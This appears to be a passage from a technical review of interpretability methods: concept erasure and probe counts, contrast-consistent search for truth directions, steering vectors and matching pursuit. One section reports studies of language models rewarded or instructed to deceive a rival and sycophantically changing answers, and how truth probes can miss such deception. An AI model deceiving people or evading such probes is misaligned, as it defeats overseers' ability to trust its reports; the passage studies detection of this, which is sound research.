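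Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and INLP on BERT, an early language model, by erasing the part of speech of each word (18 categories). LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The layer where erasure most harmed BERT's word predictions also depended on the method. It was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE. Since INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions, the researchers could not tell how much of its effect came from losing the part of speech.

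One-step erasure has limits too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that linear scores can still rank examples usefully when the class means are equal. Suppose that along some direction, 90 percent of class A have the value 1 and 10 percent have −9, while class B has the same distribution with the signs reversed. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing. Yet a random member of A scores higher than a random member of B 81 percent of the time, and a threshold at zero classifies 90 percent of examples correctly.

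Estimation error also matters, because δ has to be estimated from a sample. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this on synthetic activations with 1,024 dimensions, only one of which determines the label. It measures the remaining label information by AUROC, the probability that a new probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 means no information. After mean projection, the AUROC was 0.881 with 100 examples and 0.572 with 8,000. A successful second probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a second direction.

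### One concept, one round or two

Some researchers have nevertheless drawn conclusions from the count. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, applied a close relative of INLP to video networks. They trained probes until performance fell to chance and reported that distinguishing possible from impossible events required about 20 features. An object's direction of motion required 40 to 50, rising to 80 near the output. They took this as evidence that the networks spread each physical quantity over many dimensions.

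Jin and colleagues prove that such a count cannot by itself support this conclusion. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables. The label is the sign of S, N is irrelevant noise, and the activation is

x = (S + aN, N),

where the number a sets how much noise mixes into the first coordinate. The mixing loses nothing, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S for any a.

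If a = 0, the best linear probe points along (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves only N, which is independent of the label, so INLP stops after one round.

If a = 1, the best probe points along (1, −1), because (S + N) − N = S. Projecting it out leaves the perpendicular direction, (1, 1), and the value along that direction is proportional to (S + N) + N = S + 2N. This still contains S, so a second probe succeeds. S + 2N has a variance of 5, and its covariance with the label is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The best remaining linear predictor therefore has an R² (the share of the label's variance that it explains) of 0.637/5, or about 0.13, down from 0.637 before the first round. The second round removes the only direction left, which also removes all of N.

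The same happens at every a other than zero. After one round, the remaining R² is

(2/π)a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²),

which is positive unless a = 0. Jin and colleagues show that the result also holds if the probe has a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights.

One direction is enough for erasure at every value of a. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so mean projection sets that coordinate to zero and leaves (0, N). LEACE subtracts S from that coordinate and leaves (aN, N). Both methods keep the noise that INLP removes. At a = 1, the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

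The example matters for real networks because their coordinates are partly arbitrary. Multiplying one layer's output by an invertible matrix doesn't change the function the network computes if the next layer's weights compensate. Jin and colleagues also cite a proof by Roeder and colleagues that, for a broad class of models, data determine the learned representation only up to an invertible linear transformation. A quantity that changes under such a transformation depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the concept.

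### What "dimension" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for several quantities. Jin and colleagues separate them, and the table gives the value of each quantity in the example.

| Quantity | Meaning | a = 0 | a ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Hidden variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest directions that hold everything the activation reveals about the label | 1 | 1 |
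| Cross-covariance rank | Independent directions in which activations covary with the label | 1 | 1 |
| Linear guarding rank | Smallest number of dimensions an edit must change to guard the label | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative erasure count | Rounds until the probe fails | 1 | 2 |
| Cumulative edit rank | Dimensions that all the rounds together have changed | 1 | 2 |

The first four are equal here but can differ in other cases. For example, the cross-covariance rank is at most one for any two-valued label, no matter how many variables determine the label.

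The last two can also differ from each other, because a probe with several outputs may remove several directions per round. Jin and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. If S and N each have r coordinates and the probe predicts all of S, the edit rank is r without mixing and 2r with any mixing, although r directions always suffice for erasure. For a probe that predicts the sine and cosine of an angle, mixing raises the edit rank from two to four.

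A further test used eight-dimensional activations and a target that needed two directions, with INLP removing one direction per round. INLP took two rounds in unstretched coordinates. Stretching the space by different amounts along different axes, with the largest factor at least three times the smallest, raised this to eight rounds in all 200 trials, which removed all eight dimensions.

### When the count does not depend on coordinates

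INLP uses perpendicular projections, and stretching or shearing a space changes which directions are perpendicular. This can change the number of directions INLP removes. Rotations preserve right angles, so they don't change that number if the probe treats all directions equally.

For other transformations, Jin and colleagues prove that the whole sequence of edits can be made to correspond exactly in both coordinate systems. Before the first edit, the researcher fixes a positive-definite matrix G that defines lengths and angles for probe weights. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, G must change to AᵀGA. The probe's fitted weights, its penalty and the rule for breaking ties must also transform consistently. The scores, edit rank and stopping round are then the same in both systems.

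The covariance matrix C transforms in this way, so it is a natural choice for G. In the example above, this choice gives one round at every a. With a two-valued label and a least-squares probe, the first round makes the same edit as LEACE and leaves nothing for a second probe to detect. But common ways of stabilising a covariance estimate, such as shrinking it towards the identity matrix, generally break the correspondence.

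A count can be the same in every coordinate system without being the true dimension. For example, we could declare the a = 1 coordinates standard and carry their ordinary angles over to every other system. The count would then be two in every system, whereas using covariance makes it one in every system. Jin and colleagues therefore do not regard covariance as the correct geometry for concepts, and they ask researchers to state which geometry they used.

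### Does it happen with real probes?

In practice, probing stops when the probe's score is too low, not when the remaining signal is exactly zero. Jin and colleagues therefore tested the procedure of Joseph and colleagues on synthetic data. They drew a random angle, set S to its sine and cosine, added two noise variables of equal variance, and mixed all four variables as before into four-dimensional activations. Each probe predicted the sine and cosine, and each round removed two directions. A round counted only if the probe's R² on held-out data was at least 0.1 and its average angular error was at most 80 degrees.

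The table shows results with 4,000 samples and 20 runs per condition. Here the probe predicts S instead of its sign, so the factor 2/π drops out of the formula, and the predicted R² after one round is a²/(a² + (1 + a²)²).

| Mixing a | Predicted R² after one round | Measured R² | Runs with at least two rounds | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.002 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.052 | – | 0 of 20 | 1.00 |
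| 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 20 of 20 | 4.35 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.195 | 20 of 20 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.132 | 20 of 20 | 5.90 |

Without mixing, every run stopped after one round, while all runs with a ≥ 0.5 went on to a second. At a = 0.25, the exact theorem requires two rounds, but the probe stopped after one because the leftover signal was below the threshold. The stopping rule can therefore hide a real dependence on coordinates.

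The averages above two are unexpected because two rounds that each remove two directions should exhaust a four-dimensional space. Jin and colleagues found that about two dimensions remained no matter how many rounds they ran. A likely reason is that the probes were trained with Adam, a common optimiser that does not satisfy the conditions for perpendicular directions. When directions are not perpendicular, removing one can restore part of another, as in the earlier example of two projections.

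Sample size also affects the count. With 1,000 samples, only 15 of 20 runs at a = 1 reached a second round. With 500 samples and no mixing, 9 of 20 runs reached a second round, although one round should be enough.

The experiment is limited because it uses artificial data instead of video activations and checks the same held-out examples after every round. Jin and colleagues also had to guess the batch size (how many examples each training step uses) because Joseph and colleagues had not published it, though two other sizes gave the same split between mixed and unmixed data. Every run stopped at eight rounds, which cut off two of the runs at a = 1, so the true mean for a = 1 may be higher.

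They also used real activations from V-JEPA 2, one of the video models that Joseph and colleagues studied, with labels for whether a hand in an image was touching an object. They stretched the activations by different factors, the largest ten times the smallest, removed ten directions, and mapped the results back before training new probes. The new probes' average AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.665 without stretching. Before any removal, the average was 0.822 in both cases. AUROC after removal was higher with stretching in all 25 comparisons, but these covered only five transformations and five ways of splitting the data, and Jin and colleagues call the study exploratory.

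### What published counts can still support

Besides counting probes, Joseph and colleagues tried to steer the motion direction that a probe decodes from the activations. Changing one probe direction left an error of more than 80 degrees, while changing all of them together reduced it to less than half a degree. Jin and colleagues accept this result as evidence about the network in its own coordinates. They object only to treating the number of probes as a coordinate-free dimension.

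*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) runs INLP until accuracy reaches chance and reports the rank of the removed subspace for six traits in two language models. For refusing requests, the rank is 22 in Llama3-8B-Instruct and 26 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For capitalisation, the ranks are 22 and 35. All six ranks are higher in Qwen, but this doesn't show that Qwen uses more directions for these traits, because the two models have different coordinates and a difference in how unevenly their activations vary could produce the same pattern. The same problem affects recursive searches for directions that separate true from false statements.

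### Why order made little difference in the multilingual study

Shao and colleagues found in their multilingual study that both orders of removal worked about equally well, which seems to be evidence against order dependence. They attributed this to stable bias directions, but their algorithm suggests a simpler explanation.

For each group of languages, the algorithm sums the products xzᵀ, where x is an activation and z encodes the attribute, such as gender. It projects out the leading directions of the resulting matrix, then repeats the process for the next group on what remains. The matrix for all languages together is the sum of the matrices for the individual languages, so its columns lie in the span of theirs. If each step removes every direction in which its matrix is nonzero, the algorithm removes the same subspace whether it starts with all languages together or with the individual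 ones. The order then affects only the step at which each part of the subspace is removed. The final subspace can differ if a step removes fewer directions than this, or if it removes more, since the extra directions are arbitrary.

This makes the study weak evidence about INLP. The study's algorithm removes parts of a subspace that the data determine in advance, whereas the total subspace INLP removes can depend on the first probe.

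The outcome measure may also have hidden small differences. Shao and colleagues measured bias by how much more often a classifier correctly identified people's professions for one gender than for the other. They also fitted three existing erasers, including INLP, on English data and tested them on three languages in three models. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, the eraser changed this gap by less than 2.5 percentage points. If applying a whole method barely changes the gap, reordering its steps is unlikely to change it noticeably.

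A real mathematical dependence can have a small effect, as it did for nearly perpendicular projections. In Jin and colleagues' first example, a mixing of a = 0.1 leaves an R² of only 0.006 after the first round, which most probes would miss. A leftover that small is harmless if the goal is to make gender hard to predict. It matters more to someone counting rounds, because a more sensitive probe or a larger sample could reveal it as another "direction".

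## Is there one direction for truth, or for a behaviour?

Researchers can find many perpendicular directions that each separate true statements from false ones, but they can't infer from the number of directions how many representations of truth a network has, because a single underlying quantity can produce twenty of them. The direction a probe finds also depends on the layer, the wording of the prompt, the training examples and sometimes the random starting point.

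### Searching for truth without labels

INLP and ordinary probes need labels, which is a drawback if people want to know whether a network represents a statement as true when they can't check it themselves. Collin Burns and colleagues therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with a requirement of logical consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe the procedure. CCS

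1. turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No";
2. records the network's activation for each text;
3. centres and rescales the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that the groups no longer differ merely because their last words do;
4. trains a linear probe that converts each activation into a probability.

Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training minimises the sum over all questions of

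(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. A probe that gets every answer right and one that gets every answer wrong can both reach a loss of zero, so researchers flip all the predictions if the accuracy is below 50 percent.

Any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy this loss, not just truth. One example is whether a question has an even number of words. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for the questions that have the property, and the reverse for the others, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. Farquhar and colleagues prove this, and also show that any CCS probe can be converted into one that tracks a different property with the same loss (for a version of the loss that treats yes and no symmetrically). The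 loss therefore doesn't determine which property a probe tracks, a problem called non-identifiability. However, the theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe may be unable to compute them from the activations, and training may never reach them.

### Twenty directions with nearly the same accuracy

Burns had hoped that networks contain only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information would be enough to pick out the right one. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested this with a recursive version of CCS suggested by Nora Belrose. This method is essentially INLP without labels. It runs CCS for 20 rounds, constraining each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

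Roger tested two language models, UnifiedQA (11 billion parameters, trained to answer questions) and GPT-J (trained only to predict text). He kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 percent accuracy, and used 10 random seeds. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, the first CCS direction gave 92 percent accuracy. After that direction was removed, a second search found one with 91 percent accuracy. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, so there were at least 20 perpendicular directions that someone could have mistaken for the model's representation of truth.

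There may be many more than 20 candidates to choose from. In earlier experiments, Roger had found that combinations of the 20 directions often work well too, after some rescaling. If each direction can be either included or left out, there are about a million possible combinations.

Roger found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75 percent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Part of this comes from the flipping rule, which uses the test labels to turn a bad probe into a good one. The rest suggests that true and false answers differ along a large share of all directions in these activations. A CCS developer replied that the trained probes were still much better, since going from 75 to 95 percent accuracy removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets.

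The random start mattered less than the 20 rounds might suggest. When Roger ran ordinary CCS ten times on one dataset, the directions were similar across seeds, at least where accuracy was high. Roger counts a cosine of 0.4 between two directions as large in a space of 1,024 dimensions. That is well above chance, since random directions there typically have cosines of about 0.03, but it still corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees.

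The CCS probes classified most questions correctly because they were usually more confident in the right answer, not because their loss was low. On new examples, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, which a probe would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.4. The probes often gave confident but inconsistent answers, for instance that "Yes" and "No" were both correct.

### One quantity copied into many coordinates

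Roger initially read the result as evidence of many truth-like features. A reply in the comments gives a simple reason for doubt. Suppose that a network computes one quantity X and that each of n coordinates contains a copy of it with a little independent noise:

xᵢ = X + εᵢ.

Suppose X has variance 1 and each of 20 coordinates equals X plus a noise term with variance 0.01. Each coordinate then explains about 99 percent of the variance in X. The coordinate axes are perpendicular, so 20 perpendicular directions each predict X almost perfectly, even though the network represents only one variable.

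How many directions a sequential search reports depends on which ones it happens to pick.

| Directions picked, in order | Predictive directions found |
|---|---|
| The average of all 20 coordinates | 1 |
| Coordinate 1, then the average of the other 19 | 2 |
| Coordinates 1 to 20, one at a time | 20 |

If 20 coordinates each hold a copy of X plus noise, removing their average leaves only differences between noise terms, which contain nothing of X, while removing one coordinate leaves the other 19 copies. A least-squares probe trained to predict X would pick the average, because averaging cancels noise, and the search would stop after one round. The CCS objective favours the average less strongly. If the two classes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a probe that copies the first coordinate classifies them as well as one that averages both.

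Roger's own data fit the example's prediction. A single mean projection (removing the difference between the class means) reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50 percent, whereas 20 rounds of CCS had barely lowered it. Roger agreed that the data were redundant in the commenter's sense, and had meant only that removing the information does not require removing many directions.

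The CCS developer took the same result as a sign that there may be just one truth-like feature in practice. Many planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, and each plane corresponds to a different probe. On this view, it matters whether the 20 probes classify statements differently, which can't be determined from the angles between them.

Combining the probes would help settle whether they measure the same quantity. If 19 probes were each 90 percent accurate and made independent errors, a majority vote would be wrong about four times in a million. If they all measured the same quantity, the vote would be little more accurate than a single probe. A reader suggested combining them, and Roger expected little improvement, but the exchange ended without a test.

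### When the random start picks a different feature

The ten similar directions in Roger's seed test came from datasets in which one feature was easy to find. Farquhar and colleagues studied what happens when a second feature competes with the first. They ran each method with 50 seeds on language models including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

In the crudest test, researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. CCS probes then classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. Many, but not all, seeds produced probes that detected the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

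A more realistic test used a prompt in which a character called Alice sorted texts by topic. She got every answer right except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On a new text, a probe could then follow either the correct topic or Alice's likely answer. Almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice on texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. The runs differed only in the probe's random weights, so someone who trained a single probe would have had a roughly even chance of either result.

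The split disappeared when Alice's opinion was stated outright in each prompt. CCS then consistently learned the opinion and ignored the review. This resembles near-ties in PCA, where the starting point matters most if two answers score almost equally well. When one cluster of features clearly stands out, the seed has less effect on the result, though that cluster can still be the wrong one.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent. CCS and a version of PCA that ignores logical consistency agreed on more answers than their accuracies alone would predict, which suggests that the consistency requirement has little effect on what CCS finds. They are more cautious about what the probes found instead of truth. When Alice's opinion was explicit, a probe that only checked whether the words "positive" and "negative" matched in two places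 would have produced the same results.

### Perpendicular probes with the same answers

By 2026, researchers had a better way to compare probes than the angle between them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight the cosine by the covariance matrix C of the test activations:

aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa · bᵀCb),

where a and b are the weights of two probes. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the example of noisy copies, coordinates 1 and 2 have an ordinary cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.99. Unlike the ordinary cosine, the correlation also stays the same when an invertible matrix changes the coordinates and the probes' weights change to match.

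Ying and colleagues trained probes on one kind of true and false statement and tested them on another, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. The weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100, so the ordinary cosine depended heavily on probe weights along directions that barely affect any score.

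Their probes transferred well among five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), but mostly failed on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its own answer to a science question to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated what the user expected. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these tests, barely above chance. But a probe trained on all the datasets together worked on each of them. A common direction may therefore exist even when transfer fails, because a narrower training set may not be enough to isolate it.

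Ying and colleagues ran INLP in stages to separate shared directions from specialised ones. They extracted five directions from all domains together, then three from the four kinds of truth other than ethical, then six from the definitional, empirical and fictional statements, and finally four from each domain alone. The directions extracted from a single domain were accurate in that domain and close to chance elsewhere.

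The order of extraction is part of the definition here, because a direction counts as domain-specific only if it still works after the shared ones are removed. If the procedure had started with a single domain, its first direction would probably have transferred widely, as ordinary single-domain probes did. As with any INLP count, the number of directions at each stage may also be too high, because several rounds could find copies of the same quantity. But copies of a shared quantity should work in every domain that shares it, so they cannot explain the directions that work in only one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that general and domain-specific information about truth coexist.

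A direction that predicts truth well may still be a poor way to influence the model. In a smaller Llama model, most of the domain-specific directions slightly raised the probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones when added. The general direction slightly lowered it, and the direction for sycophantic lying lowered it more. The test contained only factual questions, which may have favoured directions trained on facts.

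### Layer, task and instruction

Even within one model, "the truth direction" can refer to different directions at different layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

A probe trained on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. It worked on both kinds only from the middle layers onwards. The early direction had captured something that matches truth in affirmative sentences and is reversed in negated ones. At layer 7, a direction that reverses in this way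 explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance, and a general truth direction explained about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent. An earlier study had looked only at layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues now regard that result as one stage of a transition across layers.

Tasks that need more computation gave weaker directions that appeared in later layers. For sums with a single operation, truth became readable only in later layers. Counting how many cities in a list of five are in a given country was harder still. On this task, a probe trained on it had an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities had only 0.57, probably because a model can compare two cities without counting. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out that length explains some of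 the decline.

Poulis and colleagues found that asking a question first was enough to change the direction. They compared plain statements with the same statements after "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the probes from the two settings were almost perpendicular, though probes from differently worded instructions were similar to one another. A low ordinary cosine is weak evidence on its own, given what Ying and colleagues found, but probes trained on plain statements also lost much of their accuracy on the instructed versions in some layers. The instruction improved transfer for probes trained on sums with two operations, which transferred weakly to factual statements without it but had an AUROC of 0.96 with it.

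Roger saw an early sign of this in 2023, when adding "That's right!" after the answer sharply reduced the accuracy of CCS probes on GPT-J's last layer. Probes that used activations from eight layers earlier were more robust, presumably because the last layer mostly holds information about the next word.

Refusal directions also vary with the prompts used to derive them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived directions from 11 contrasts between sets of prompts. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

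### When the labels fit two descriptions

Supervised probes avoid the problem of Alice's opinion only if their labels separate truth from everything else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the labels do not. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival.

On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. A probe trained only on these trials to detect truth is therefore identical to one trained to detect the prescribed answer, because the training data are the same. On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites. If the probe's AUROC for truth on these trials is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a, so a very low score for truth means a very high score for the prescribed answer.

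Jayabahu compared such probes with others trained on ally and rival trials together. The table shows their AUROC for truth at the final layer, on rival trials not used in training. The first row is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
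| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The fourth column shows that a linear probe could still recover the truth from the first three models, although the third column alone might suggest that they had stopped representing it. Mistral had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, and its ally-trained probe happened to track truth. The labels are consistent with either outcome, so we can't use them to predict whether a particular probe will track truth.

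Retraining can make the ambiguity look like a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the instructions in 14 variants and trained a new ally-only probe for each. These probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a reference prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants. For one variant, the new and unchanged probes were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on the same rival trials.

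The perfect scores in the fourth column need cautious interpretation because those probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled deceptive ones, which a developer may not have. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the input. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 later in the network, which makes simple copying less likely. But when Jayabahu applied directions from the easy version to a reward-trained Gemma on the harder one, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, so the direction for a bit stated in the prompt was evidently not a general direction for truth.

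### Steering does not single out a direction either

Directions can also be tested by their effects instead of their predictions. This means steering the model with a vector v and observing how the output changes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this test cannot identify a unique direction.

Their theorem concerns small changes. Let o be the network's output scores for all possible next tokens, and let J be the matrix of their rates of change with respect to the activation. Steering with strength α then gives approximately

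o ≈ o₀ + αJv,

where o₀ is the output without steering. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect. Multiples of n have no effect either, so whenever such an n exists, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions are equivalent to v.

The argument is sound for one prompt under the linear approximation, but it needs a nonzero vector n that has no effect on the output. A language model has far more possible tokens than activation dimensions, so J could in principle have no such vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that only some directions have much effect in practice, which makes the equivalence approximate. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

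Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B covered five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, the steering vector v was the average difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. The experiments compared steering with v alone to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector, using automatic classifiers to score the resulting texts. The average difference between the two kinds of steering was 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Vectors extracted with a second method, based on PCA, had cosines with v between −0.54 and 0.32, and the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

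These results support a weaker claim than the theorem. The perpendicular vectors changed the next-token scores by 54 to 105 percent as much as v did, so the outputs differed, but mostly in ways that the classifiers did not measure. In a separate test with several kinds of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations on ordinary prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers for these two traits, but that noise would also make the small differences elsewhere less informative.

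Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limit as "representational, not functional". Someone who only wants politer text can use any vector that produces it, but claiming that the model represents politeness along that vector requires a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. They suggest assumptions such as sparsity or statistical independence, but did not test whether these would be enough.

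## Can greedy sparse coding choose the wrong atoms?

Greedy sparse coding can choose the wrong atoms even when the dictionary contains all the right ones. It picks whichever atom best matches what remains of the activation, and an atom that resembles a mixture of two correct atoms can score higher than either. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggested sparsity as an assumption that might single out one direction among many, but this only works if the algorithm finds the sparsest code, and greedy algorithms sometimes don't.

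### Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit

Finding the best sparse code is hard in general. In *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang (1993) introduced in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, is a fast substitute. Given a fixed dictionary of unit-length atoms and an activation x, the algorithm

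1. sets the remainder r to x and every coefficient to zero;
2. computes the dot product of r with each atom, and picks the atom d for which it is largest in absolute value;
3. adds r·d to the coefficient of d;
4. subtracts (r·d)d from r, and goes back to step 2 until r is small enough or the steps run out.

If the atoms are perpendicular, the algorithm recovers a combination of m atoms exactly in m steps. If they overlap, subtracting one atom can restore part of an earlier one, as in the example of two projections, and the algorithm may have to pick the earlier atom again.

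*Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) fixed this by using least squares to refit the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far after each new choice. The remainder is then perpendicular to all of them, so the algorithm never picks an atom twice and finishes in at most as many steps as there are atoms. Refitting takes extra computation. In one of the paper's examples, it took 3 to 8 times more computation to reach a given accuracy, although in another, where the signal combined just three atoms, plain matching pursuit took about 20 times more.

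Refitting changes the coefficients of the chosen atoms but cannot drop an atom from the list, so a wrong atom chosen early still counts toward the limit.

### A blend that beats its parts

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.529), and the activation is (1, 1, 0), which is the sum of the first two. The first two atoms each have a dot product of 1 with the activation. The third has a dot product of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so both algorithms pick it first.

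Subtracting 1.2 times the third atom leaves (0.28, 0.28, −0.635). The first and second atoms now tie at 0.28. The table shows what happens if the method picks the first.

| Step | Atom chosen | Squared error, matching pursuit | Squared error, orthogonal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Third | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | First | 0.482 | 0.4375 |
| 3 | Second | 0.403 | 0 |
| 4 | Third again | 0.290 | – |

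With two atoms allowed, orthogonal matching pursuit ends with a squared error of 0.4375, while the first two atoms would have given zero. A third step corrects this, because the refit sets the unnecessary third atom's coefficient to 0. Plain matching pursuit corrects it only gradually. The third atom's coefficient falls from 1.2 to 0.864, then to 0.622, and approaches zero without reaching it.

The result depends on the first choice. If we forced either algorithm to start with the first atom, the remainder would be (0, 1, 0), the algorithm would choose the second atom next, and the code would be exact.

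The tie also makes the code sensitive to tiny differences in the input. In its second step, the algorithm picks the first atom for (1.01, 1, 0) but the second atom for (1, 1.01, 0). Someone reading these codes would conclude that the two activations contain different features. Davis and colleagues describe matching pursuits as chaotic maps, so this sensitivity isn't limited to this example.

### When greedy selection is safe

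Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gives a condition under which this cannot happen. Let the columns of Φ be the correct atoms, and let ψ be any other atom in the dictionary. The vector c = Φ⁺ψ, where Φ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Φ, lists the coefficients with which the correct atoms best approximate ψ. The exact recovery condition is that

‖Φ⁺ψ‖₁ = |c₁| + |c₂| + … < 1 for every wrong atom ψ.

The reason is short. As long as the algorithm has picked only correct atoms, the remainder r is a combination of correct atoms, so

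r·ψ = c₁(r·φ₁) + c₂(r·φ₂) + …

A wrong atom's score is at most |c₁| + |c₂| + … times the best score of any correct atom. If this sum is below 1 for every wrong atom, the method picks a correct atom in every round.

In the example, the best approximation of the third atom by the first two has coefficients 0.6 and 0.6. They add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. If the third atom were (0.4, 0.4, 0.825), the sum would be 0.8, and orthogonal matching pursuit would recover every combination of the first two atoms.

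The algorithm can still code some activations correctly when the condition fails. Tropp proves that if the condition fails for a set of atoms (and sparse codes of that size are unique), the algorithm fails to recover some combination of those atoms. Here, it picks the third atom first only if the two true coefficients have the same sign and the smaller is more than two thirds of the larger. The activation (1, 0.5, 0) gives scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the algorithm recovers it exactly. The same two features can therefore get a correct code when one is much stronger than the other and a wrong one when they are about equally strong.

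Nobody knows the correct atoms in advance, so Tropp also gives a test that uses only the dictionary. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. The condition holds for every combination of m atoms if

m < ½(1/μ + 1).

With μ = 0.05, this guarantee covers up to 10 atoms, but in the example μ is 0.6, so it covers only one. Real activations are never exactly sparse, but if m ≤ 1/(3μ), orthogonal matching pursuit with m atoms has an error at most √(1 + 6m) times the lowest possible. For ten atoms, that factor is 7.8. The bound applies only to the approximation error, so the chosen atoms could still be wrong.

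In the worst cases, orthogonal matching pursuit picks every wrong atom in the dictionary before any correct one. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) describes one such case, a signal built from 10 atoms in a dictionary of 1,024. Each of the other 1,014 atoms contains a little of the signal itself, which gives it a dot product of 0.45 with the signal (scaled to length one), compared with 0.32 for each correct atom.

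A less contrived example in the same paper is a signal made of two sine waves with almost the same frequency. Matching pursuit first picks a frequency between them, then makes a long series of corrections and never identifies the pair. Chen and colleagues propose basis pursuit as an alternative, which chooses all the coefficients together by minimising the sum of their absolute values. It finds both frequencies.

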